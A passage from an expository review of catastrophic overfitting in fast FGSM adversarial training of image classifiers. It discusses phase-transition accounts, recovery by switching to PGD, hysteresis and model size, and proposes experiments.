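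Even real slowing down would be evidence for only some kinds of threshold. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) distinguishes three causes of sudden change. A stable state can disappear as conditions change, noise can push a system out of a state that is still stable, or conditions can change too quickly for the system to follow. Slowing down may be weak or absent in the last two cases. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (Dylewsky, 2022) notes that an abrupt change in a measured quantity may not mean that a stable state has disappeared.

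Pan's account of the collapse as random drift is closest to the case in which noise drives the change. It is hard to reconcile with critical slowing down, which requires a restoring force that weakens before the collapse. If the training loss never pulls the weights back along the harmful direction, there is no such force.

### No barrier in the training loss

A barrier between the two states would be evidence for a first-order transition. Pan found no barrier in the training loss, which stayed nearly flat along a straight path from a robust network to a collapsed one.

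A threshold could still exist, because FGSM training keeps recomputing its perturbations and so does not simply move downhill on that loss. In the invented model with g = 0.16, two opposing rates produce the dividing point at c = 0.8, which requires no hill in the loss.

A direct test would resume FGSM training from several points along Pan's path. If runs started on one side of some point return to the robust state and runs started on the other side collapse, that point is a boundary between two stable states. The sharp drop in PGD accuracy along the path does not show where this boundary is, because a network that has lost some robustness can still recover with further training.

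### Recovery and dependence on history

Bai Li and colleagues found that recovery can be very fast. They trained two PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM-RS for 30 epochs. In the epoch records, one stayed robust and the other collapsed around epoch 26. When they examined the last five epochs at ten-batch intervals, they saw that the seemingly robust network had also suddenly lost its robustness but recovered within a few batches, while the other network never recovered.

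They concluded that FGSM-RS succeeds mainly because it recovers from collapses. With a random start, the attack can sometimes find a harmful direction after a collapse, and training on the resulting examples can restore robustness. To test this, they removed the random start and switched to PGD training for a few batches whenever validation accuracy dropped sharply. The network lost its robustness several times and recovered each time. When they put the random start back and kept the PGD batches, collapses became much rarer, so the random start also helps prevent them.

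Their final method checks a validation batch every 20 training batches and switches to ten-step PGD for 20 batches if robust accuracy has fallen by more than ten points. Twenty batches contain 2,560 images, about 5% of an epoch. Averaged over five runs, this method was more robust than 30-epoch FGSM-RS and much faster than full PGD training:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 accuracy | Minutes |
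|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, 30 epochs | 83.41% | 46.14% | 12.35 |
| FGSM-RS with PGD batches after a drop | 83.54% | 48.43% | 28.32 |
| PGD | 83.43% | 51.74% | 166.45 |

Gradient masking could have inflated the recovered networks' accuracy under PGD, so Bai Li and colleagues attacked one network immediately after it recovered. Its accuracy was 40.22% under PGD-10, 39.41% under PGD-50 and 38.68% under FAB. These similar results make masking unlikely, although all three attacks use gradients and so could be affected by it.

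Such fast recovery suggests that a newly collapsed network is still close to a robust one. It also fits the feedback loop, in which training against a strong attack restrains curvature again. A useful control would be to train an ordinary, non-robust network on the same few PGD batches and compare how much robustness it gains.

The two 30-epoch runs also suggest that robust and collapsed states can both persist under the same settings, as they do near a first-order transition. This evidence is weak because the learning rate was falling to zero in the last epochs, so the collapsed network had little chance to change. Kim and colleagues' ResNet-18 stayed non-robust for more than twenty epochs and then recovered by itself, so a long collapse is not necessarily permanent.

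Pan's experiments suggest that recovery is harder if the attack stays weak. In one control, Pan responded to a drop in robustness by changing the loss function without resetting the weights, and the run ended with 7.05% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another run did reset the weights but still collapsed five times in 31 epochs. Repeated collapses would be surprising if each were a rare accident, and they suggest that conditions in that run kept pushing the network out of the robust state. But the running average may already have drifted by the time of each reset, which would also make repeated collapses more likely.

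Zhao and colleagues restored stable FGSM-RS training after an epoch on clean images, so an adversarial attack is not the only way back.

None of these experiments tests for hysteresis in ε, in which a collapsed network would stay collapsed at radii where a newly trained network remains robust. To test for it, researchers would raise the radius slowly during FGSM training until the network collapses, then lower it again at the same learning rate. They would have to train long enough at each radius, because any network retains some effects of its earlier training. Bai Li and colleagues did raise the radius from 4/255 to 8/255 during training, but they switched from FGSM-RS to PGD at the same time and never lowered the radius again.

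### Model size

A phase transition should get sharper as the system grows. Larger networks seem more prone to the collapse. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* reports that a WideResNet-28-10 collapsed earlier than a ResNet-18 under FGSM training. De Jorge and colleagues found the collapse harder to prevent in the WideResNet.

These results show that the threshold may move with model size, but they do not show that the transition gets sharper. A sharper transition would mean that the share of collapsed runs rises more steeply with ε in wider networks. Measuring this would require many seeds at closely spaced values of ε for several widths of the same architecture. Comparing a ResNet-18 with a WideResNet-28-10 is not enough, because they also differ in depth and design.

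Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network also collapsed suddenly, so an abrupt collapse does not require millions of weights. The collapse could still be a phase transition, because even this network had 3,072 input values per image and a large training set, and one of these may be the size that matters for the transition. In Xing and colleagues' comparison, FGSM collapsed at a smaller radius when the training set was larger, but they tested only six radii and could not tell whether the transition also became sharper.

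### How the three accounts fit together

The landscape, masking and transition accounts mostly describe different parts of the same event. Nonlinearity can serve as the order parameter, because it is low while FGSM works and high after the collapse. Gradient masking describes the state after the change. The transition account describes the shape of the change but not its cause. The upward push g in the invented model could come from non-robust features, growing weights or a noise-sensitive filter, and the result would look the same.

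Gradient alignment is a convenient order parameter, but it doesn't measure changes in the gradient's length. The ratio ⟨p, g′⟩/G, which compares the slope of the loss at the two ends of the FGSM step, is a better candidate.

The accounts differ in what they predict for the loss on fixed training images, measured every few batches without label smoothing. If training moves towards masking because a weaker attack lowers the loss, the FGSM loss should start to fall unusually fast as soon as the attack weakens. If curvature grows as a side effect of learning robust features, the attack should weaken first and the loss should drop only later. The transition account predicts that the collapse depends on history and gets sharper with size, which the other two do not require, but it makes no prediction about this timing.

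Lowering the radius after a collapse would further distinguish the accounts. In the landscape account, FGSM should become useful again once its step is too short to pass the peak in the loss, so robustness could return. If the gradients are useless even close to the image, as in severe masking, a smaller radius should not help. FGSM was still effective at 3/255 against the collapsed network that *SORA* tested, so continued training at that radius or less might restore the network's robustness. If robustness returned only well below the radius at which new networks begin to collapse, the gap between the two radii would be the first direct measurement of hysteresis in catastrophic overfitting.
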